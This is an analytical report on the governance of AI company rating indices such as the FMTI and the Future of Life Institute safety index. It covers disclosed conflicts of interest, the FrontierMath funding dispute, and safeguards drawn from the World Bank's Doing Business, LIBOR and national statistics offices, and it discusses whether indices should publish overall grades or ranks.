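The FMTI team discloses more about its own ties. Wan and colleagues end their 2025 paper with a statement on each of the eight authors, and say they deliberately took a broad view of what counts as a conflict of interest. Four have worked for or with AI companies, and a fifth, Rishi Bommasani, helped write rules that the paper discusses.

| Who | What the paper discloses |
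|---|---|
| Kevin Klyman | Took a job at Google in October 2025 |
| Percy Liang | Postdoctoral researcher at Google, 2011–12; consultant to Microsoft, 2018–23; co-founder of Together AI since 2022 |
| Shayne Longpre | Intern at Google in 2022 and 2024 |
| Sayash Kapoor | Worked at Meta until December 2020 |
| Rishi Bommasani | Co-wrote the EU's code of practice |
| The Stanford centres that house the index | Partnerships with Google and IBM, among other industry relationships |

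Klyman's move to Google is the most direct conflict, because Google is one of the 13 companies in the index. The team says that it finalised all scores before October, that Klyman had no part in the project afterwards, and that Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. The paper's timeline is slightly less precise, with finalising the scores and writing the paper both in a last stage from September to December. The two accounts are compatible if the team finalised the scores in September.

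However, people usually discuss a job before they start it, and the statement does not give a date for those discussions. The team scored in July and August, and argued with companies over the results in August and September. Google's result shows no sign of favour, since its score fell from the year before, and readers can check the published report.

The index does not score Together AI, Liang's company, but some financial interest remains. Together AI sells computing power and access to open models, so it benefits when developers release their model weights. The FMTI gives only one point in a hundred for releasing them, and open developers did better mainly because they disclosed more about data and computing power.

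The partnership with IBM may attract more suspicion, since IBM came first by a wide margin. The team says these affiliations did not affect its method, data collection or scoring. An outsider can test part of that claim by reading IBM's published answers, but it is harder to test whether a partnership makes a company more willing to take part or more familiar with what the scorers want.

Bommasani, who leads the index, was one of the 13 experts who wrote the EU's code of practice. The index's paper discloses this in a footnote, but its conflict-of-interest statement lists no ties for Bommasani because it covers only affiliations with companies. The paper also reports that companies that signed the code scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that did not (45.0 against 33.8). IBM accounts for most of that gap. Without it, the signatories' average falls to 37.9 and the gap to about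 4 points.

Wan and colleagues do not claim that the code caused the gap, and say that it has probably had little effect so far. But they expect EU law to raise future scores, partly because they designed the indicators on training data to match the EU's disclosure template. If scores do rise, the rise will count as a success for rules that the index's leader helped to shape. Bommasani's work on the code is also a qualification for leading the index. Few people understand AI disclosure well enough to write an index of it, and governments want their help too.

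An index can also be influenced by the interests of organisations whose work it uses. Two of the Future of Life Institute's four safety benchmarks come from the Stanford centre that partners with Google and IBM. Another comes from the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, is listed in the FMTI paper as one of the team's contacts at xAI. xAI nonetheless got an F in the domain that uses these benchmarks. The institute's research on the quality of whistleblowing policies was supported by a nonprofit that helps AI industry insiders who want to report risks, and that therefore has its own view of what a good policy contains.

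### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The FMTI team published its ties alongside its scores. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, announced its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in November 2024 and disclosed the funding for it only later. The benchmark consisted of hundreds of very difficult problems, which Epoch AI kept private so that developers could not train their models on them.

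On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of the benchmark's problems, up from about 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a user of the online forum LessWrong pointed it out and wrote that many of the mathematicians who had supplied problems had not known about OpenAI's support.

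Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open about its partnership with OpenAI. Besiroglu said that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back for checking. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally. Epoch later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them.

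No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and wanting a hard test is a legitimate reason to pay for one. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, and it scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported. Epoch said the gap could have innocent explanations, since OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, on a different selection of problems. But for the first month after OpenAI reported the 25% score, most people who read it did not know that OpenAI had paid for the test and had seen most of the answers.

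## What protects raters from pressure, and do AI indices use it?

Raters resist pressure best when outsiders could detect a distorted score and when nobody with a stake in the result controls the raters. The AI indices publish their criteria and much of their evidence, which helps outsiders detect distortion. They publish much less about who must approve a late change, who checks the scores, or what protects a scorer who objects. Legal guarantees of independence help less than they seem to. In Argentina, Greece and the United States, people who produced official statistics were removed or prosecuted after publishing or defending figures that a government or its supporters disliked.

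### Which safeguard closes which gap

The fullest list of safeguards comes from the two 2021 reports on Doing Business, the World Bank index whose staff altered scores under pressure. Alfaro and colleagues identify three threats: interference by the Bank's managers, interference by national governments, and the Bank's sale of advice to countries it also scored. Machen and colleagues make recommendations about the index and the Bank's culture. The table matches the proposals to the weaknesses they address.

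| Weakness | Proposed safeguard | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cannot point to a rule that an order breaks | Written, enforced procedures | Machen and colleagues |
| One manager can change the method | Approval by senior management | Machen and colleagues |
| Officials see ranks while the data can still change | No ranks outside the team until the report is final | Machen and colleagues |
| Late data changes escape notice | Tighter controls during and after internal circulation | Machen and colleagues |
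| The team checks its own work | Regular audits by people outside the team | Machen and colleagues |
| The Bank's leaders control every check | A permanent external board that repeats the calculations before publication | Alfaro and colleagues |
| Outsiders cannot rebuild a score | Published data (both), with individual answers and code (Alfaro and colleagues) | Both |
| Governments lean on the experts who supply data | Anonymity for all experts, and more of them | Alfaro and colleagues |
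| Staff fear for their jobs | Publicised rules against retaliation, and fewer short-term contracts | Machen and colleagues |
| The Bank earns money from countries it scores | A ban on paid advice about raising scores, and separate staff | Alfaro and colleagues |

If the rules had been written down, staff could have cited them when given orders that broke them. But a written rule does not bind a manager who can rewrite it, which is the reason to require more than one person to approve a change.

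Requiring approval by senior management would probably have stopped the late change of method that lowered Azerbaijan's score, because a single director ordered it. It would have done little to protect China's score in 2017, because the request for approval would have gone to the offices of the Bank's president and chief executive, which were pressing for a higher rank. An external board avoids this problem if the Bank's leaders cannot dismiss its members at will, a condition that Alfaro and colleagues do not discuss.

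Holding back the ranks would keep officials from seeing how far a country was from the rank they wanted. Country specialists could still catch mistakes in the drafts, because they can check one country's data without seeing the other countries' data needed to calculate its rank.

A log of late changes works mainly because someone has to sign for each one. It has to record when and why the team reopened a question, as well as the reason for the new answer. In China's case, the reason given for the new answer would have looked sound, and only the timing would have raised suspicion.

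Publishing experts' raw answers would let outsiders see where a final score differs from them. Doing Business never released its questionnaires or individual answers, and did not document how staff reconciled conflicting ones. But publication can expose the people who answered. According to Alfaro and colleagues, the index often relied on one or two experts for a topic in a given country, and an official could easily guess who they were. Alfaro and colleagues therefore propose drawing a larger group at random from a pool of qualified people, and collecting no data in countries where the Bank cannot guarantee anonymity. The Bank's April 2021 manual still gave governments a central role in nominating experts.

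Fear of retaliation is the hardest problem to fix. The Bank already had policies against retaliation, and Machen and colleagues recommend publicising them and offering several ways to report a concern. But such policies do little to protect consultants, because the Bank can decline to renew their contracts. Using fewer short-term contracts, which the investigators ask the Bank to consider, would protect them more.

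The Bank ended Doing Business on the day it released the investigation, so it never tried these proposals on the index that prompted them. Its next index is therefore a better test of the proposals.

### What the World Bank's new index adopted

The World Bank began planning a replacement for Doing Business within months of canceling it. The Bank's *Business Enabling Environment Concept Note* (2022) describes an annual assessment that would advocate policy reform and "inform specific policy advice". The Bank later renamed it Business Ready, or B-READY. The group that had produced Doing Business was to lead it, according to BusinessWorld's *World Bank drafts new report to replace canceled ‘Doing Business’*.

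Early critics questioned the decision to build a successor at all. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that the Bank consulted in March 2022, said the request smacked of "indecent haste" and that the proposal made no apparent attempt to justify the project. Bretton Woods Project's *B-Ready for more ill-founded private-sector solutions* (2023) complained that the Bank had ignored civil society's calls for an independent evaluation. Both groups object to what the Bank measures and how quickly it moved, but neither alleges that it altered B-READY data.

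According to Engineering News' *World Bank project to produce open-access investment climate reports for 180 countries*, the Bank promised to publish everything its investment climate project collected, including raw data, scores and calculations, with tools for repeating the results. It has kept much of that promise. San Martin and Huryol (2025), in *B-READY 2025*, checked the second edition for the Bank's reproducibility service. They ran the code on a new computer in about 35 minutes and reproduced every dataset and every figure or table that contained results. The Bank has made public all the code, from data cleaning to the final charts, and a list of digital fingerprints of the data files, which readers can use to check whether a file has changed since the reviewers made the list.

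This check usefully confirms that the published scores follow from the data files, but it would not have caught the changes to China's data. The reviewers also work for the Bank, and outsiders need permission to repeat the whole calculation because some of the data are restricted.

B-READY's rules on changing data address the weakness that mattered most in 2017. In the global index, only the experts who answered a question can change their answers, and staff cannot modify the results, according to a comparison in the World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025), which covers a sister product that scores cities within a country. Experts nominated by governments fill in the same questionnaires, but the Bank uses their answers only to validate those of private experts. A manager who wanted a higher score for one country could no longer ask the team to reconsider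 a law. The pressure could move to the private experts, so their anonymity matters even more than it did in Doing Business.

The rules for the subnational product are looser. Staff may change an answer if they have evidence, but they must record the evidence and their reasons, and topic leads and supervisors must approve every change. The team also needs at least three private-sector questionnaires for each topic in each city before it can process the data. These safeguards are an improvement on Doing Business.

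The subnational product is weakest on the firewall. A government can pay for the assessment through Reimbursable Advisory Services, the same type of contract that created the conflict of interest in Doing Business. The client government also helps choose the topics and cities, and it may see the report two weeks before publication. Under the manual, the team takes account of a country's political cycles when setting the timetable. The Bank's country office must clear the report, whereas Alfaro and colleagues wanted country managers to have no role in approving Doing Business.

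Paying for measurement is less troubling than paying for coaching to raise a score, and the Bank has reasons to consult a government about which cities to study. Subnational reports also don't rank countries against one another. But staff and budgets can move between the subnational reports and the global index with their managers' consent, and each team uses the other's data for validation. The Bank also prefers both to use the same experts in a country's largest city. The ban on changing private experts' answers limits how far a paid project could affect the global index, and separate staff would limit it further.

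The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025), which covers 101 economies, describes itself as an interim edition and says a full edition in 2026 will complete B-READY's three-year rollout. Doing Business ran for more than a decade before staff reported the alterations, so a few years without a similar report are encouraging but limited evidence that B-READY's safeguards work.

### How regulators treat benchmarks and ratings

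Financial regulators faced a similar problem with LIBOR, an interest rate that determined payments on loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day, a panel of large banks estimated what they would pay to borrow from other banks. When the dollar panel had 16 banks, the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight.

If a bank shifted its estimate by 0.08 percentage points and stayed among the middle eight, the average moved by 0.01 points. On a $1 billion contract lasting three months, 0.01 points is worth about $25,000, and banks held far larger positions. Traders therefore asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to raise or lower them. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted low figures to avoid looking weak. Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to British and American authorities in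 June 2012, and other banks later paid more.

In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's market regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. They put one organisation, the administrator, in charge of each benchmark and ask it to:

- publish its method, and explain and consult on any important change to it;
- manage conflicts of interest and set up a body to oversee its own work;
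- say how far each result rests on expert judgement;
- give the people who submit data a code of conduct;
- handle complaints, and have an independent auditor check its work periodically;
- keep records for five years, including records of judgement calls.

The principles are voluntary, but the European Union wrote much of their content into a regulation on benchmarks that has applied since 2018. They also fit a graded index well. An index producer that followed the third point would have to explain how much each grade depended on reviewers' judgement.

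The principles improved LIBOR's governance, with a new administrator and supervision by the British regulator, but they could not supply the evidence LIBOR lacked. IOSCO wanted benchmarks to be based on real transactions, and by then banks rarely made the kind of loan that LIBOR measured. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, head of the regulator, described one version of the rate for which twelve banks submitted estimates every day, though they had made only fifteen potentially qualifying loans in all of 2016. Regulators replaced LIBOR with rates based on actual borrowing, and the last panel of banks submitting dollar estimates ended in June 2023. An AI index that relies on companies' own accounts of their internal practices has the same problem, even if its scorers are honest.

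The EU has since extended this kind of supervision to ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Regulation 2024/3005 entered into force on 2 January 2025 and has applied since 2 July 2026. Firms need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to sell such ratings in the EU, and existing providers had until early November 2026 to apply for it. They must disclose their methods and manage conflicts of interest. The legal entity that issues the ratings may not also sell consulting, the same separation that Alfaro and colleagues wanted at the World Bank.

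The regulation allows providers to charge the companies they rate, and relies on separation, disclosure and supervision to contain the conflict of interest. It also bars ESMA and other public authorities from interfering with the content of ratings, since a supervisor that can withdraw a licence could otherwise put pressure on raters. The rules are aimed at commercial ratings sold to investors, not at nonprofits that grade AI companies for free. They have applied for only five months, so there is little basis for judging whether they work.

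### When law failed to protect the statistician

National statistics offices usually have stronger legal protection than any private index, so they are a good test of how well the law can protect raters from pressure. Three cases show this protection under strain.

In January 2007 Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistics institute. Guillermo Moreno, the commerce secretary, had demanded the names of the shops where her staff collected prices. She had refused because the law on statistical secrecy protected the names, but that law did not protect her job. For years afterwards, official inflation stayed at around 10% or below while private estimates were more than twice as high. Prices that the economist Alberto Cavallo collected from supermarkets' websites rose by about 20% a year from late 2007 to early 2011, against 8% in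 the official index.

In 2011 the government fined private consultants 500,000 pesos each for publishing their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, then began announcing the average of the consultants' estimates each month. In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina, the first time it had censured a member for inaccurate data. It lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the index. Independent data exposed the false figures long before any legal remedy took effect.

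Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, became head of Greece's new independent statistics authority in August 2010. That November the authority revised the government deficit for 2009 from 13.6% of national income to 15.4%. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, accepted the figures, but Greek prosecutors charged Georgiou with harming the country by inflating the deficit. Courts repeatedly dropped and revived the case until 2019.

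Georgiou escaped that charge but received a two-year suspended sentence in 2017 for breach of duty, because he had sent the deficit figures to Eurostat without first putting them to a vote of the authority's board. The European code of practice for statistics gives the head of a statistics office sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had violated Georgiou's right to a fair trial, because its supreme court had not explained why it refused to refer the question to the EU's court.

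The conviction also complicates the case for requiring several people's approval. A vote can stop one manager from improperly changing a figure, but it can also let a hostile majority block a correct one. The Greek case is a reason to let a second person question a change to the method or the data and have the objection recorded, but not to let a committee vote on results.

**The United States.** On 1 August 2025 President Trump ordered the dismissal of Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours earlier, the bureau had reported only 73,000 new jobs in July and had cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump said the numbers were rigged, without offering evidence. The bureau routinely revises its estimates because some employers answer its survey late, although these revisions were unusually large. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed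 to the post in his first term, condemned the dismissal as groundless.

The law sets a four-year term for the commissioner "unless sooner removed", so it gave McEntarfer little protection. The bureau's procedures protected the figures better. Career staff compile them, the commissioner sees them only when they are complete, and the bureau fixes its publication dates long in advance. The next report, on 5 September, was also bad news for the government, showing 22,000 new jobs in August and revising June to a loss. That suggests the staff kept working as before, but not that they would do so under a commissioner chosen for loyalty.

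No government can dismiss the people who run the main AI indices, but they have no protection like a fixed term. A nonprofit's staff depend on its board and donors, and university researchers often depend on short contracts and industry partnerships.

### How the AI indices compare

The next table compares two AI indices with the subnational version of B-READY, which scores conditions that governments create and has a detailed public manual. The entries come from each producer's own documents on its method. "Not stated" means that those documents contain no such rule, though the producer may have an internal one.

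| Safeguard | Future of Life Institute | FMTI | Subnational B-READY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | Method and grading sheets published; no fixed weights | Full specification of every indicator published | Public manual and methodology handbook |
| Approval of method changes by more than one person | Not stated | Advisory board and AI researchers reviewed the new indicators | Not stated |
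| Results held back until final | Not stated | Companies see draft scores | Embargo, but clients and donors may see the report two weeks early |
| Log of late data changes | Not stated; evidence closed on 3 June 2026 | Average effect of companies' corrections published | Evidence, reasons and approval recorded for each change |
| Outside audit of scores | Not stated | Not stated | Three to five peer reviewers, chosen by the project team |
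| Published evidence | Evidence and survey answers, but not individual grades | Reports and scores for each company | Dataset, but not experts' identities |
| Protection for staff who object | Not stated | Not stated | Ethics office advises staff and takes reports of undue influence |
| Firewall against paid advice | Not stated | Not stated | None; clients may pay for the assessment |
| Funding and conflicts | Reviewers chosen for "absence of conflicts of interest"; no rule on donors stated | Authors' ties to companies and the centres' partnerships disclosed | Possible funding sources listed |

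Both AI indices are strongest on publication. Wan and colleagues have put the full specification of each FMTI indicator online, so an outsider can check a point against the specification and the company's report. The Future of Life Institute shares its evidence just as openly, but outsiders cannot see how the evidence led to a grade. The Institute's fixed closing date for evidence also has some of the effect of a log. Staff shared the evidence with the reviewers on the day collection closed, so a company could not improve its grade with a later announcement.

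The lack of a firewall against paid advice matters little for a producer that sells none, and neither description mentions such sales. The lack of a stated audit matters more, particularly for the institute. An outside auditor could confirm that the institute had copied seven people's grades correctly, averaged them as described and applied the same grade boundaries to every company. This would take little time because it would involve no new judgements about safety.

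Some of these protections matter less for SaferAI's ratings than for the others, because SaferAI applies its criteria to published safety frameworks that anyone who doubts a rating can read. The remaining discretion is in how its staff interpret the criteria, and an outside scorer could test that by rating a few frameworks independently.

Among indices that rank governments, Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index most directly raises the question of a firewall between advisers and scorers. Oxford Insights is a consultancy that advises governments, and a client that climbs in the ranking can present the rise as a result of the advice it bought. Readers therefore need to know whether the people who score a government have also advised it. The World Bank's experience suggests that barring staff from scoring their own clients is not enough, because colleagues can lobby the scorers.

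### Should reviewers' grades stay confidential?

The Future of Life Institute does not explain in its methodology why it keeps individual grades confidential. A good reason would be that the reviewers work in a small field where the rated companies hire graduates, fund research and decide who gets early access to models. A reviewer whose F for a company became public might grade that company more leniently the next time. OpenAI's subpoena to Encode, whose president sits on the panel, shows that this concern is plausible, although the subpoena arose from a separate lawsuit.

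Confidentiality also lets reviewers disagree without having to defend each grade in public. Alfaro and colleagues recommend the same protection for the experts who supplied data to Doing Business.

But those experts supplied evidence, while the institute's reviewers decide the result. People who decide results are usually accountable for them, as the FMTI's scorers are because they publish under their own names. When the panel is secret, readers also can't tell whether a grade fell because the company's conduct changed or because the panel's members changed.

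An average grade can hide disagreement among reviewers. If four reviewers give a company two Bs and two Fs in one domain, the average is 1.5, a D+. Two C−s and two D+s also average 1.5, so the published grade would be the same, even though the first four reviewers disagree about whether the company is good or failing and the second four agree that it is weak.

Alfaro and colleagues wanted to combine anonymity with openness by publishing every expert's answer without a name. That works well with many experts but poorly with seven, because not every reviewer grades every domain, and a reader who knows their specialities could guess who gave which grade. Giving each reviewer the same code in every edition would make them even easier to identify, because the code that first appeared in July 2026 would belong to Robert Trager, the only new member.

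To show the effect of a change in the panel, the institute might publish a second average that covers only the returning reviewers, but this could reveal a newcomer's grade. If three returning reviewers average 1.0 in a domain and all four reviewers average 1.5, the newcomer's grade is 4 × 1.5 − 3 × 1.0 = 3.0, a B.

The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain, which would separate the two cases above without naming the reviewers who gave those grades. Some risk of identifying reviewers would remain where only two or three people graded a domain. Only someone who can see the full list could answer questions about individual reviewers, such as whether a new member changed the trend. An auditor bound by confidentiality could do this and publish only the conclusion. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but at present they have to trust the institute with no check.

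## Should an index publish an overall grade or ranking?

An AI safety index can reasonably publish an overall grade if it also publishes the component grades and shows how much the overall grade depends on the producer's choices. The case for numbered ranks is weaker. Governments have changed laws to climb rankings, but nobody has shown that a single rank changes behaviour more than a set of separate grades would. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, dropping just one of the six domains could change the order of the bottom five companies.

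### The dispute over Doing Business

The World Bank argued about its ease of doing business ranking for more than a decade. In 2008 the Bank's own evaluators found faults in the ranking but thought it worth having. In 2013 an independent panel asked the Bank to drop it, and the Bank refused. In 2021 Alfaro and colleagues also recommended dropping it, along with the overall score.

The critics mainly objected that the weights were arbitrary. For example, one measure of how well courts enforce contracts covered both whether a plaintiff can have the defendant's property seized before trial and whether a woman's testimony counts as much as a man's. No calculation can establish how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. AI indices face the same problem when they average a company's whistleblowing policy with its plans for controlling very capable systems.

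The earlier reviews also objected that a small legal change could move a country many places and that a few experts' answers could decide a rank. Readers could not tell whether a better rank meant less regulation or better regulation. The ranking also implied policy advice that the research did not support. Alfaro and colleagues added that ranking countries "invites" outside interference. Bank staff altered data for the 2020 edition to change which countries appeared among the most improved.

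The Bank's management gave two replies. One was that the ranking drew attention and made governments compete, and the 2013 panel accepted that the report would lose influence without it, at least in the short term. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) quotes a 2005 Bank staff paper that made the same point, saying that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". It also found that Doing Business received about 65% of the online media mentions among eight indices of business conditions. But most of the other seven rank countries too, so the Bank's name and its yearly publicity campaign must explain much of its lead.

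Management's other reply was that somebody else would rank the countries if the Bank did not. Alfaro and colleagues agreed that this was likely and that outsiders might make more mistakes. They still preferred an outside ranking, because the Bank and its clients would take it less seriously. That makes sense for a lender whose rankings shaped its own projects. The argument is weaker for an AI index, because its producer lends nothing and anybody can rank nine companies from a published table in a few minutes.

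Rated entities may have their own reasons for wanting a ranking removed. Doshi and colleagues quote the economist Steve Hanke defending the Doing Business ranking against a Chinese-led effort to remove it. China's interest does not make the critics wrong, but a producer that drops its ranking just after a complaint will look as though it gave in.

### Do ratings change behaviour?

The Future of Life Institute says it wants its index to influence companies by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Doshi and colleagues, who combined several methods, provide the most detailed evidence that such pressure can work.

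Of the 26 countries covered in 51 news stories from 2016 that cited senior officials on the Doing Business index, half had publicly committed to a target rank. In 2012, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, set a goal of raising the country from 120th place to 20th by 2018.

More than 50 governments also had committees that used the index's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with such committees rose 11 places on average, while the others fell 13. Countries with committees gained about one place per reform, compared with about half a place for the others. Governments that cared most about their rank were presumably the most likely to set up a committee, so they might have climbed without one. Doshi and colleagues also did not know when each committee began work. Still, the larger gain per reform suggests that these governments chose reforms for their effect on the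 ranking.

To test the effect of the ranking itself, Doshi and colleagues studied four measures of how hard it is to start a firm in 134 countries. The Bank had published data since 2002 but did not rank every country until 2006. All four measures were already improving before 2006 and improved faster afterwards. After allowing for the earlier trend, only two still showed a change in 2006. The number of procedures fell by about an extra 2% and the cost by about an extra 5%, and both results were only weakly significant. The Bank had introduced its ratings gradually, which makes a sudden effect hard to detect, but it began ranking all the countries at the same time, so there was no unranked group to compare them with.

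Doshi and colleagues got clearer results from an experiment in which they asked 150 American investment professionals how likely they were to recommend investing in an unnamed country, on a scale from 1 to 7. Everyone saw the same four economic facts, which were true of India. One group was also told that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another was told that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank.

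| Comparison | Difference in willingness to recommend |
|---|---|
| Ranked 30th, against ranked 130th | +1.1 points |
| No rank, against ranked 130th | +1.0 points |
| Ranked 30th, against no rank | +0.2 points (could easily be chance) |

A bad rank put investors off, but a good one hardly attracted them. The penalty for a bad rank, compared with no rank, shrank to 0.6 points and became less certain after adjusting for the investors' backgrounds. Real investors know far more about a country than the four facts in the experiment. The experiment compared a rank with no rank, so it cannot show whether the country's separate scores on ten topics would have influenced investors just as much.

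Even when a ranking changes policy, the change may not help the people it is meant to help. Alfaro and colleagues cite research that found almost no correlation across countries between the World Bank's estimates of the time needed to start a firm and the times firms reported. Doshi and colleagues compare reforms made for the ranking to teaching to the test, but take no position on whether the reforms were good. The World Bank's evaluators found some lasting benefits in their 2022 study. In several countries, the agencies that governments had set up to improve their Doing Business results went on to tackle wider problems. But they also advised the Bank against using such indicators as explicit goals for its projects.

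### What AI companies did when the FMTI scored them

The best evidence from AI is that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each in the FMTI's 2024 edition. Wan and colleagues report that every company scored in both 2023 and 2024 published something new, and that some set up internal processes for responding to the index. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer got about half of their points from new information.

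Some of these points required more sensitive disclosures than others. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models, which competitors would like to know. Several others earned points by clarifying that they had not used human labour to create training data, which is useful information that a company loses nothing by disclosing.

The average of 16.6 leaves out the five companies that declined to write reports. The team also asked companies for the information directly, and that request alone may have led to some of the disclosures. A producer could test this by asking companies for the same information without telling them it will publish a total.

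The 2025 results are less encouraging about reputational pressure. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46, close together in the middle of the table. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. That would fit how investors reacted to good and bad ranks.

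Other explanations fit equally well. The five companies have similar lawyers, competitors and trade secrets, so they might have disclosed similar amounts without the index. Meta's record also counts against the idea that these companies work hard to protect their position. Its score roughly halved between 2024 and 2025, leaving it ninth out of 13. If a low place had harmed Meta, it could have avoided some of the fall by repeating what it had already disclosed.

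The evidence suggests that public comparison can change what organisations publish and which rules they adopt, at least for a while. It does not show that the comparison has to be a single number.

### Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and a gap of 0.01

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked Z.ai fifth with a score of 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87, but the domain grades would put Alibaba Cloud ahead.

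| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | D− |
| Current harms | C− | C− | F |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D− | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D |
| Average of the letters | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Published score | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Published place | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Alibaba Cloud matches Z.ai in five domains and beats it in governance, so averaging the letters puts Alibaba Cloud ahead. The institute's result differs because it averages numbers and uses letters only for display. An F can stand for anything from 0 to just under 0.7, so Z.ai probably scored higher than Alibaba Cloud in some of the domains where they share a grade.

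The institute's order is the better supported of the two because its calculation discards less information. But a gap of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful, since the two companies could swap places if one reviewer changed one domain grade by a single step, such as from a D to a D+.

The example also strengthens the Bank's argument that outsiders would produce worse rankings. A journalist who had only the letter grades would rank Alibaba Cloud ahead and could not find the error. The institute could prevent this by publishing each domain's numerical score alongside its letter. Doing so would not reveal any individual reviewer's grade.

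### Recalculating the index under other choices

Uncertainty analysis measures how much a result depends on choices that the producer could reasonably have made differently. The OECD's 2008 handbook on composite indicators recommends it. The producer first lists those choices, such as the weight of each domain, the treatment of missing evidence and the membership of the review panel. It then decides which alternatives are plausible, such as any weight from 10% to 25% for each domain. A computer picks a combination at random, recalculates every company's score and rank, and repeats this thousands of times. The producer then publishes a range for each company that contains, say, 90% of its results.

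The same method works for reviewers. With a panel of seven, the producer can recalculate the grades without each reviewer in turn (seven recalculations) and then without each possible pair (21 more). If a company's grade stays the same in nearly all of them, it does not depend on one harsh or generous reviewer. The Future of Life Institute could do this privately and publish only the ranges for overall scores. These would reveal little about individual reviewers, because each overall score combines grades from six domains.

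Outsiders can already do a simple version of this for the domains. The table below shows the places each company could take in the July index if the institute dropped any one of the six domains and averaged the other five. The institute publishes only letter grades for each domain, so the calculation allows for every score a letter could represent, using the boundaries for the overall grades.

| Company | Published place | Possible places with one domain dropped |
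|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5 to 7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 5 to 7 |
| xAI | 7 | 5 to 8 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 7 to 9 |
| Mistral | 9 | 8 or 9 |

Removing any one domain leaves the top four companies in the same places. Among the other five, removing the current harms domain matters most. xAI got an F in it, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C−. Without it, all three would average between about 0.64 and 0.78, and they could not be ranked from the published figures. If the institute published its domain scores as numbers, that would remove some of the uncertainty in these ranges.

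Changing the weights can also put Meta below Z.ai, but only if the change is large. Z.ai beats Meta in just one domain, current harms. If the other five domains shared the rest of the weight equally, current harms would have to count for at least 38% of the total, compared with 17% now. Someone who thinks current harm matters far more than written plans might defend that weight. No weighting could put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, which has a better grade in all six domains.

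The producer chooses which alternatives count as plausible in an uncertainty analysis, so it can make a ranking look firmer by considering only small changes. The analysis also doesn't check the underlying evidence. If a company misdescribes its testing or the indicators leave out something important, every recalculation will repeat the error.

### Bands, profiles and scores without ranks

A producer that wants to keep readers' attention without publishing exact ranks can, for example, put companies into bands, as credit rating agencies do with bonds. Wan and colleagues similarly describe three groups of companies in the 2025 FMTI, with average scores of 78, 36 and 15. Bands work well when the gaps between them are much larger than the likely error. In the July safety index, the two widest gaps fall on either side of Meta, which suggests a band for the top three, one for Meta, and one for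 the remaining five.

The institute's letter grades are already bands, but most are only 0.3 or 0.4 points wide, so a tiny change can push a company across a boundary. OpenAI lost its C+ when its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. The institute could reduce this problem by changing a company's grade only when its score passes a boundary by at least 0.1. Under that rule, OpenAI would have kept its C+ and Meta would have stayed at a D, while Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek would still have dropped. However, a company's grade would then depend partly on its previous grade. xAI would have a D− with a score of 0.65, while a newcomer with the same score would get an F.

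An index could also publish a profile, with a separate grade for each domain and no overall grade. A profile lets readers apply their own priorities, so someone worried about whistleblowers can look at governance alone. It also limits the damage from a method break. The two indicators that the institute added in 2026 affected only one domain grade, current harms, but they also made the overall grade harder to compare with earlier editions.

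Profiles still need weights to combine the indicators within each domain. They also make it easier for companies to advertise only their best grades. Anthropic, for example, could advertise its B+ for information sharing and leave out its D+ for existential safety. And 54 grades for nine companies are hard to fit in a headline, so some journalists would calculate their own averages. Publishing an overall grade beside the profile avoids the worst of these problems.

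A producer can also publish overall scores without ranks, for example by listing companies alphabetically. B-READY, the World Bank's successor to Doing Business, publishes scores by topic and no overall country ranking. Leaving out ranks does little to stop people comparing companies, because readers can sort a short list themselves. It matters more for how the producer describes change. The Future of Life Institute listed xAI's drop from fourth place to seventh among its main findings, and Axios repeated it. But in December 2025 the companies from fourth to eighth place were all within 0.19 points of one another. With the other scores unchanged, xAI could have fallen from fourth to seventh by losing only 0.16 points. It actually lost 0.52, and the change in rank alone doesn't show how large that fall was.
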